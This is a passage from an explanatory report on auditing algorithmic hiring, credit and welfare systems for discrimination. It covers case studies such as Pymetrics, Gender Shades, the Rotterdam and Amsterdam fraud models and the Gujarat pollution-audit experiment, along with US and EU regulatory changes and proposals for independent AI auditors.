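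Much of this is due to how the product works. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who applied to a second company was often assessed on the same performance. In some cases the same model made both assessments, because 42 of the models served positions at more than one company.

The researchers also asked Pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and got results for 939 of the applicants. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations, but few people can apply everywhere. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely to the kinds of jobs that similar applicants had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the chance that all would be rejected below one in a thousand, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

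The most extreme cases involved few people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and only 522 applied to exactly ten positions. Every model rejected 4% of those 522, or about 20 people.

It is also unclear how much the shared vendor is to blame for repeated rejections. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large US employers, and found that employers' rejections were close to independent of one another. But Kline and colleagues had designed these applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate human recruiters might also agree about who is weak. Without a measure of ability, nobody can tell how many of the repeated rejections in the Pymetrics data were mistakes.

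Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether a shared algorithm leaves more people without work. If ten people apply for nine jobs, one will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or nine. Even if all the employers rank people identically, the first hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on, so someone rejected by one employer may still be hired by another.

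This is a good reply to the claim that shared software raises unemployment, but it doesn't address who ends up unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, sharing one would be more likely than using several to shut out the whole group. They also note that sharing may make discrimination easier to detect, because the results come from one ranking. In the Pymetrics study, for example, one vendor's records covered 156 employers.

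Repeated rejection is not necessarily discrimination in the legal sense. If every model rejects someone for being too cautious in a game, that person may not belong to a disadvantaged group, and an auditor who compares only groups would miss the repeated rejections.

### What the data agreement allowed

Pymetrics gave the independent researchers far more access than most outsiders get. Under the agreement they signed, which they published with the study, the company could review a paper for 30 days before publication and have confidential information removed, but it had no veto. If the findings were bad, the company could start fixing the problem and have the paper mention its efforts.

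In return, the researchers could use the data only for the agreed project and could not share it. Their access expired at the end of 2025, and they had to delete the data within 24 hours of the agreement ending. Either side could cancel with 30 days' notice, so the company could have stopped the work early, although it apparently never did.

These terms protect applicants' privacy, but they make the results harder to check. ProPublica published the data behind its COMPAS investigation, which let another researcher find the error that had inflated its reoffending rates. Bommasani and colleagues have released their code but not the records, so anyone who wanted to check for a similar mistake would need a new agreement with the company. The published results also do not name the 156 employers.

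### Testing without permission

When a company sells its software to anyone who will pay, independent researchers can test it without negotiating with the company. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries to include enough people with darker skin. None of the programs had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but the error rates for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%.

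The companies could have reported good overall accuracy and hidden this gap. Buolamwini and Gebru found it because they chose the test data themselves and looked at combinations of sex and skin tone.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, *Gender Shades* | Error rate in the 2018 retest |
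|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the original study all improved, and all did better than the two it had not named. This is some of the best evidence that public criticism can lead companies to repair their products. But it covers only five companies, and the three named in 2018 knew what kind of test to prepare for, so they may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on the photographs their customers use. Amazon publicly disputed the retest, arguing that classifying a face by sex is a different task from identifying a person.

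Outsiders still find faults by testing products themselves. *Humanless Resources?*, Privacy International's July 2026 investigation of two AI recruitment platforms, reports that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The campaign group also found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI versions lacked obvious information. These findings concern reliability and don't show that either platform disadvantages a protected group.

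### Welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Nobody can buy access to the software a city uses to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists can sometimes get it through freedom-of-information law, which private employers generally don't have to obey.

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, used such requests to obtain a fraud-detection model from Rotterdam and the data behind it. It published the results with *WIRED* and Dutch partners in 2023. The model was trained on past investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' subjective impressions. The reporters changed one characteristic at a time and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's risk score. A high score could lead to an intrusive investigation of someone who had done nothing wrong.

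Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office warned that it could produce biased results. The reporters' work didn't end its use, but it gave the public a much more detailed account of how the model had treated people.

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system, called Smart Check, and gave reporters unusual access to the project. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published their investigation in 2025. The model used 15 characteristics and left out obvious ones such as nationality, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reduced this gap by giving some past cases more weight in training.

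The city then tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Amsterdam abandoned the project. The city tested the model itself and acted on the results before the reporters published, so the case is partly a success for internal auditing. But other cities could learn from the failure only because Amsterdam let outsiders describe it. As at Pymetrics, a model that passed before release treated real applicants differently.

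### Who gets examined, and who has to answer

Outsiders study the systems they can get data on, which are not always the ones that affect the most people. More than 60% of the hundred largest US companies used HireVue's hiring software in 2023. Yet Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group that has independently studied hiring algorithms in use on a large scale, and they know of no workable way to get similar data from other vendors.

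Companies also have an incentive to withhold data from researchers. Pymetrics shared its records and is now named in a published finding of adverse impact, while a vendor that refused every request is not. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study will discourage companies from sharing data or asking applicants for their race. They recommend that legislators consider requiring companies to give researchers access, as the EU has done for very large online platforms.

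Journalists bring the findings to people who would never read an academic paper, but they can change details when they do. Dunham (2026) wrote in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that 26% of Black applicants had applied to positions where the software "discriminated against their racial group". In fact, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. The word "discriminated" also needs care, because adverse impact is not the same as unlawful discrimination.

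Even an accurate finding doesn't oblige anyone to respond. Marketplace could not reach Pymetrics for comment for its story *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. The study does not name the employers, so they can stay silent too. A Black applicant who played the games in 2021 and heard nothing back cannot learn from the study whether the job was one of the 82 jobs.

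## Should regulators do the auditing?

Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions but could not make any employer explain it. A regulator with the right powers could have demanded explanations and taken legal action against employers that had no good one.

### What only a public body can do

Most outside auditors see only what a company agrees to show them, but many regulators can require it to show more. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum cites the Australian competition regulator's inspection of the algorithms behind Trivago, a hotel-comparison website. The regulator found that Trivago's rankings favoured hotels that paid it higher commissions, not those with the cheapest rates. An outsider could have noticed that the top offer was often not the cheapest, but would have struggled to prove that commissions were the reason. A court later fined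 Trivago A$44.7 million for misleading customers.

With that kind of access, a public body can sometimes prove discrimination from a single complaint. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled on a credit company's refusal to lend a man money for an online purchase. The company's scoring system gave men fewer points than women and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. The tribunal banned the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

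Some agencies can order more drastic remedies. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy algorithms they trained on data they should not have collected, according to the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024).

Regulators can also require the same records from many companies and compare them. Suppose 25 employers use one vendor's tool, and at each of them it passes 10 of 20 applicants from group A and 7 of 20 from group B. For any one employer, z is about 1, so an auditor working for that employer would rightly call the result inconclusive. A regulator with all 25 sets of records can combine them:

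Z = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₅) / √(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₅)

Here d is the gap in selection rates at each employer, and v is the square of the denominator in the usual z formula. The combined Z is 4.8, which would almost never occur by chance. The calculation compares applicants only with others at the same employer, so it avoids the false disparities that can appear when groups apply for different jobs. Gaps in opposite directions would still cancel out, so the regulator would also have to check each employer's results separately.

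Since 1990, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act has required many US lenders to tell regulators each applicant's race and sex and whether they approved the loan. No federal law requires employers to report anything similar about job applicants.

### Auditing, checking and setting the standard

Regulators do not have to carry out every audit themselves. They can also check other people's audits, or write the standard that auditors apply.

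| Role | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing systems directly | The Australian inspection of Trivago | The regulator can see inside the system and act on what it finds | It can examine only a few systems |
| Checking other people's audits | New York City's review of 32 companies' published audits | Each check costs less | Companies that never published an audit escape |
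| Setting the standard | The Uniform Guidelines in the United States | One document reaches every company | One bad rule weakens every audit |

Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools on the market and a regulator has enough staff to audit 20 thoroughly each year. Auditing them all would take 50 years. Random checks can still deter cheating if the penalties are large enough. If a vendor saves $50,000 by submitting a flattering audit and has a 2% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $50,000 / 0.02, or $2.5 million, to make cheating unprofitable. If cheaper checks let the regulator cover 100 tools a year, that threshold falls to $500,000, which is close to the most New York could fine an employer for using one unaudited tool every day for a year.

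The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum suggests that regulators could support outside auditors by accrediting them, helping develop standards, specifying what companies must disclose and to whom, and making sure auditors get enough access. It also heard that companies often do too little after an audit, partly because the people affected have no means of redress. It thinks regulators could use their enforcement powers to change this.

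### What public auditors have found

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which scrutinises the Dutch government, examined nine government algorithms in 2022. The simplest helped send traffic fines to the right address, and one of the most controversial predicted where crime would occur. The auditors used a framework they had published the year before, covering governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

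Only three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The police had not checked their crime-prediction system for bias. The national identity office had outsourced the software that checks the quality of passport photographs and could not verify for itself that it worked correctly. The auditors warned that this could lead to discrimination.

The Court mainly checked whether agencies had their algorithms under control. It did not measure how each algorithm treated different groups, so its results can't show how many of the nine algorithms discriminated. It also cannot fine anyone. It reports to parliament, which can question the minister responsible.

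The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Others guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity from their names, which the regulator considered too inaccurate for monitoring bias properly. Some also collected far more personal information than they needed and kept it indefinitely. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted nearly all of them in full and the rest in part.

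This is a better response than most independent researchers get. But although the regulator can order an audit, these companies had volunteered, and firms with more to hide were presumably less likely to take part. The regulator didn't name the companies in its findings or publish selection rates, so a candidate whom one of these tools had filtered out could not have learned that from the published results.

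A later Dutch case concerned discrimination more directly. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk score to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents got higher scores. Journalists publicized the problem in 2023, after lawyers noticed that almost all the students they defended came from migrant families.

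DUO held no data on students' ethnic background. It commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit, which obtained group totals from the national statistics office that did not identify individual students. The totals showed that DUO had disproportionately selected students with a non-European migration background. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the system was discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

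Several kinds of auditor contributed to that result. The journalists chose the target, the commissioned auditor measured the disparity, the statistics office supplied data that no private body could have obtained, and the regulator made the legal finding. The result still came too late for students who had lost their grants years earlier.

### Do regulators have the technical staff?

Engineers who can examine a complex model can usually earn more at the company that built it than at a regulator. A regulator may also need a psychologist to assess a hiring test and a doctor to assess a health algorithm, but neither would have enough work to fill the year.

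Governments have dealt with this partly by sharing experts. In 2020, France set up PEReN, a team of data scientists and engineers that works for several regulators. The European Commission opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in 2023 to help it supervise large online platforms. Neither specialises in discrimination, but an equality regulator could use the same arrangement. A regulator can also hire specialists for a single case, as DUO did.

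These solutions take money and depend on regulators using the help available, which New York City's department failed to do when it reviewed published audits. Much of such a review is checking whether a report contains the required figures and whether they add up, which doesn't take an expert in machine learning.

Regulators who lack staff have good reason to limit how many complex models they examine themselves, but they should still ask companies for their selection rates.

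### How US federal policy changed

Regulators answer to governments, which can change. In April 2024, federal agencies including the Justice Department, the EEOC and the Federal Trade Commission affirmed in a joint statement that existing civil rights law applies to automated systems. They warned that bias could come from unrepresentative data, models that even their developers do not fully understand, or use in circumstances the developer had not considered. The EEOC had already published guidance on how hiring software could cause disparate impact.

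After returning to office in January 2025, President Trump removed two of the EEOC's Democratic commissioners. For much of the year, this left the commission without the quorum it needs for major decisions, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel. In April 2025, Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate impact cases a lower priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. When it announced its 2026 legal opinion, the Justice Department quoted the order's main objection, that disparate impact doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ.

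The EEOC then closed its disparate impact investigations (CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans*). The appointment of a second Republican later restored its quorum and gave the party a majority.

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the disparate impact rules, as the EEOC interpreted them, were constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied in June that they were not. The EEOC also planned to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, and had sent its proposal to the White House for review by October (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The National Law Review notes that listing this plan on the regulatory agenda shows the EEOC's intent but does not change existing law.

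### The argument over the Justice Department's opinion

The department's central claim is that a disparity should matter only as a clue to intentional discrimination. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, courts should hold an employer liable only if the circumstances suggest a significant likelihood that it meant to discriminate. Three restrictions on disparate impact claims follow from this:

- An employer would have to show only that its practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Courts would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job.
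- The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap.
- The person suing would also have to prove that an alternative is equally effective and no more costly. If that is open to reasonable debate, the employer would win.

The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to how much evidence the Uniform Guidelines require. To show that a test predicts job performance, an employer must document 34 "essential" items, including averages, measures of spread and any statistical adjustments. The guidelines do not require a validity study if a procedure has no adverse impact, but the office says an employer often can't know this without first comparing results by race. On this argument, the audit itself is objectionable because it makes employers think about race.

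The National Women's Law Center responds in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026) that the law has never punished disparities alone, because an employer can always defend a policy by showing that the job requires it. Congress wrote this defense into Title VII in 1991. The Center adds that the Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Wards Cove*, even though Congress reversed part of that decision, and on *Callais*, a 2026 Supreme Court case about voting rights.

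The critics are right about the law as it stands. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a briefing by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change to the statute. Courts can also disagree with the office. In March 2026, a federal court in California rejected one of the office's interpretations, on funding for the consumer finance regulator, according to the National Women's Law Center. But the Supreme Court might eventually accept the department's argument, since it read the Voting Rights Act in a similar way in *Callais*.

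The complaint about paperwork has some merit, especially for small employers, but the EEOC could shorten the list of 34 items without presuming that tests work. That presumption looks particularly weak for hiring software, since Rhea and colleagues got inconsistent scores from personality tools. An employer that doesn't have to check validity may never discover such faults.

### The end of yearly reports on race and sex

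On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop collecting yearly EEO-1 reports (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Since 1966, larger employers had reported how many men and women, and how many people of each race, they employed in each job category. The reports typically covered about 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026).

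The commission had first voted for the change in July. In its proposal, it said that the data was unnecessary for enforcing the law and that the benefits of collecting it were smaller than the burden on employers and the commission (Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Lucas put the cost to employers at hundreds of millions of dollars. She also argued that the reports encourage discrimination, because after 2020 some companies published their figures, set diversity targets and paid managers for meeting them. The EEOC can still use subpoenas to get demographic data during an investigation.

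Former Democratic commissioners and EEOC lawyers told Olson and Savage that there was little evidence that companies routinely used the data for quotas. They said that tracking the figures prompts companies to look for unnecessary barriers in their own policies.

Kalpana Kotagal, the remaining Democratic commissioner, gave an example that doesn't fit the usual political divide. In an investigation of Vallarta, a Californian supermarket chain, the EEOC alleges that the company failed or refused to recruit, hire or promote people who were not Hispanic. The yearly reports had shown that nearly all of Vallarta's employees were Hispanic.

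The reports could not prove discrimination by themselves. They counted employees, not applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate an impact ratio. If 2% of a company's engineers are Black, its software may be rejecting Black applicants, or few Black people may be applying. The reports mainly helped the EEOC decide where to look. Karla Gilbride, the agency's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that enforcement would now take more time and work. Subpoenas do not replace the reports, because the agency first has to decide whom to investigate.

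### What the changes do to audits

Without the Uniform Guidelines, auditors could still calculate impact ratios, and New York City's law separately requires it. But they would no longer have the EEOC's support for using the 0.8 threshold, for examining smaller gaps that are statistically significant, or for testing validity when a gap appears. Auditors and their clients could then more easily choose a convenient standard.

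The loss of records could matter more. The guidelines require employers to keep enough demographic data to assess disparate impact. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reminded its members of this requirement and advised them to continue collecting the data. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, some employers may stop asking applicants about race and sex, which would leave auditors with even more missing data.

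The end of the yearly reports also creates a problem in New York. Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare the racial groups that federal rules require employers to report, instead of listing the groups itself. If the federal rules no longer require any, an employer could argue there is nothing left to audit. A court might well reject this and apply the categories in force when the city passed the law, but the City Council could remove the doubt by listing the groups in the law. Reporting laws in California and Massachusetts also largely build on the federal categories, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis.

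The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion affects some audits less than others. It concerns Title VII, which does not cover disability, and the Office did not consider age claims, which fall under a different statute. Two of Mobley's three grounds are therefore outside the opinion. The Office also accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, so even under its opinion an employer can't safely ignore a large disparity. Private lawsuits over disparate impact can also continue.

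The US case is strong evidence that public auditing can shift with politics. In little more than two years, the EEOC went from warning employers about biased software to dismantling the rules for detecting bias. This would have affected private auditors too, because they use the same rules and categories. Legislators can make a standard harder to reverse by putting it in a statute rather than agency guidance and letting more than one public body enforce it.

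### State regulators

The United States already has several enforcers of this kind. In July 2025, three months after the president's order, Massachusetts's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that its underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. An applicant with a good financial record could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted on their loans.

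Campbell also alleged that the company automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest did not admit breaking the law. It agreed to introduce written rules for governing and testing its models and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. Because the company settled, no court examined the statistics behind the allegations.

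California's civil rights regulator has focused on setting standards. Its rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant to discrimination claims. These rules should help auditors in California even if federal record-keeping rules disappear, though people in other states may have no such protection.

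### Equality bodies in Europe

Each EU country has at least one equality body, a public organisation that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Two EU directives from 2024 require governments to keep these bodies independent, give them enough staff and money, and let them investigate suspected discrimination and take part in court cases. Member states had until June 2026 to comply.

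The AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including equality bodies, additional powers over high-risk systems. An equality body investigating a résumé screener can obtain the documentation that the Act requires the developer to keep. Since the amendment of July 2026, it requests this documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If the documentation is not enough to show whether the system breaks equality law, the equality body can ask that authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve the equality body closely in it.

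This arrangement partly solves the staffing problem, since the equality body contributes its knowledge of discrimination and the other authority arranges the technical work. It could also provide an outside check on developers' self-assessments, which most high-risk systems would otherwise not get. But the equality body has to know which system to ask about, and a rejected applicant who complains to it may not know that software was involved.

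Equality bodies can already act on evidence from others. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a complaint that Facebook's algorithm showed job advertisements to men and women according to stereotypes. The campaign group Global Witness had placed advertisements and recorded who saw them. Those for mechanics went overwhelmingly to men and those for receptionists to women. The institute concluded that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex and had not shown that its algorithm was justified. The judgment was not binding, so the institute could not order Meta to change the algorithm.

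European governments can weaken these bodies too. Hungary abolished its Equal Treatment Authority at the start of 2021 and moved the work to the national ombudsman. The 2024 directives should make it easier to challenge a government that underfunds an equality body or interferes in its cases, but they are too new to have been tested much.

The documentation powers are newer still and will be of limited use for hiring and credit systems until the developers' postponed duties take effect in December 2027. Even then, the developer of an older, exempt system may never have had to write the documents an equality body needs.

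## What makes an auditor independent and competent?

Companies usually choose and pay their outside auditors, so an auditor who reports problems risks losing the client. New York's hiring law still counts such auditors as independent, and *Outsider Oversight* notes that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act did too.

The same arrangement has caused problems in other industries. *Outsider Oversight* reviews research showing that car owners who can choose their own inspectors prefer lenient ones and are less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Researchers have found similar patterns in credit ratings, factory inspections and accounting.

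An auditor also needs the skill to find discrimination, and neither skill nor honesty guarantees the other. An independent, honest auditor may not know, for example, that pooling data from several jobs can hide a disparity.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year.

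The rules required each audit team to have members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and to renew its certificate every two years. They also barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

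The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
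4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The half whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants that had stayed in the old system. The table shows the results for airborne particles, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. "Just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of that limit.

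| Share of readings just below the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded this limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

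Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants under the new one. Differences in skill or character between firms therefore can't explain the result. These firms could measure pollution accurately but were more willing to report it when the plant wasn't their client.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly through cleaner waste water. However, the share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57% to 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

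The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks, and an auditor who is checked but wants repeat business still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

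The paper tentatively estimates the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and put them in place in 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and the plants pay a fixed price (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). India's national government adopted random assignment in its environmental audit rules in August 2025, but under those rules an official's finding overrides the auditor's, and nobody has to publish the reports (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*).

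### How much of this applies to software?

An auditor of hiring software has the same conflict of interest, and most of the same remedies apply. A city could assign an auditor to each employer and collect the fees itself. Suppose 200 employers each need an audit costing $20,000. Re-checking a fifth of the audits at the same price would raise the total cost from $4 million to $4.8 million, or $24,000 per employer. An auditor who distorted ten reports a year would have an 89% chance of facing at least one re-check.

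Some re-checks would be easier than in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, and an honest auditor and re-checker can get different readings. Two people who calculate impact ratios from the same hiring records in the same way should get the same answer. But a re-checker who uses the file the employer gave the first auditor won't notice if the employer left out half of the rejected applicants, so the re-checker would need to take the records directly from the system.

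Rewarding accuracy would be harder here than in Gujarat, where each pollutant had a legal limit and a standard method of measurement. An employer's impact ratio depends on the cut-off, how the auditor groups the jobs, and how the auditor treats applicants who didn't give their race. Two competent auditors could make different choices and publish ratios of 0.75 and 0.85 for the same employer. Someone would have to settle the method before paying auditors according to how closely their results match a re-check.

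Random assignment also requires a list of the companies that need an audit. Gujarat's regulator could identify the plants that needed one by what they made and how much waste water they produced. In New York, an employer that expected a strict auditor could decide that its software falls outside the law.

There also have to be enough good auditors. Gerchick and colleagues found that only 11 auditors had produced New York's published reports. If some are incompetent, random assignment will send companies to them. Learning how a complicated hiring system works can also take a long time, so assigning an auditor for several years may be better than choosing a new one every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditing.

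### What changed after Enron

Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer. Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from Enron and feared losing a very profitable client. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study by Causholli and colleagues that found this temptation beyond Enron. Auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later.

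Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, sets standards for their work, inspects samples of their audits, and can fine or ban them. The act also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

Research reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* offers some evidence that the inspections improved audit quality, partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Auditors the board could inspect also did better work than those it couldn't, who were mostly abroad.

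But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, testified that companies should have to change audit firms periodically. Congress required only a change of the partner in charge. The evidence on such changes is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but knows less about the business.

The board's inspectors concluded that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick many of these audits because they look risky, so the average audit is probably better, and an opinion without enough evidence can still be correct. Even so, these rates are high for a profession with licences, detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections.

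Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. In 2019, KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, agreed to pay a $50 million penalty after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and revised their paperwork in advance. Some of its auditors had also shared answers to internal training exams. Gujarat's re-checks were unannounced, which prevented auditors from revising their work beforehand. An AI oversight board would also have to keep its inspection plans secret.

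Like any regulator, an oversight board can lose political support. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the Senate dropped the plan.

### Proposals for AI auditors

*Outsider Oversight* proposes a similar board for AI, inside a public agency or as a separate institution. The board would set the scope of audits, discipline auditors who break the rules, and decide whether to ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. In New York, such a ban could stop an auditor from advising an employer on whether the law covers its software and then selling that employer the audit. The paper also argues that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay for the audit. Either change would go further than the reforms after Enron.

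The cost would depend on how much the board demanded. *Outsider Oversight* cites an estimate that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million each on Sarbanes–Oxley's financial reporting requirements. That figure covers far more than the accounting board, and a hiring audit should cost much less, but even a modest fee would burden a small software developer more than a large one.

The board would also certify auditors. *Outsider Oversight* prefers accreditation by a professional body over a government licence, and would open it to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. An auditor who sold a company's secrets to a competitor would lose the credential. This could make companies more willing to share data, but someone would have to pay for exams, investigations and appeals.

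Certified auditors would get access to companies' systems through a regulator. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), Deborah Raji suggests the Federal Trade Commission could share its existing access with qualified outsiders. Auditors could sometimes test a model without receiving a copy. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software through an interface that lets companies protect their models. A similar interface could work for tests with paired résumés, but an auditor looking for disparate impact would also need applicants' records, which would require stronger privacy protection.

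Having a regulator arrange access would also stop a company from deciding what the auditor sees. *Outsider Oversight* describes a study of audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that missed several major violations. The study's author blamed this partly on managers, who had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

The paper's other main proposal is a national register where people could report harm from algorithms. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly collects reports of side effects, and a cluster of them can prompt a closer look. Complaints can be a good guide. Those about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But residents of poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems like bad roads, so a register could direct auditors away from the people at greatest risk. It would also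 be better at finding faults that applicants can notice, such as a test that doesn't work with a screen reader, than at finding gaps in selection rates.

Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the New York interviews to set conditions for a good auditing law. The law should:

- define which systems need an audit;
- set standards for auditors' conduct and for overseeing them;
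- guarantee auditors the data they need;
- use measures that capture the actual risk, while accepting that not every risk fits a number;
- make audits lead to real changes, with results that the public can read and challenge;
- punish companies that don't comply heavily enough that they can't treat the penalty as a business expense.

Only the second of these six is mainly about the auditor. Meeting them all would cost governments money, especially for inspectors who can demand documents and visit companies. More encouragingly, auditors in Groves's study said that even New York's weak law had led some companies to adopt broader checks on their AI.

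Farley and Lansang, whose 2025 Harvard note takes financial auditing as its model, expect compulsory audits to create a profession by giving auditors steady work. Government oversight would make their reports more trustworthy, and legislators would require more audits as the public came to value them. They also argue that audits could speed up progress in AI instead of just adding to companies' costs.

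This is plausible for the number of auditors but less so for their quality. Gujarat had compulsory audits, qualified professionals and official oversight for more than a decade, yet the reports were so unreliable that the regulator barely used them. A government that copied financial auditing without changing who hires the auditor could get the same result.

### What exists in late 2026

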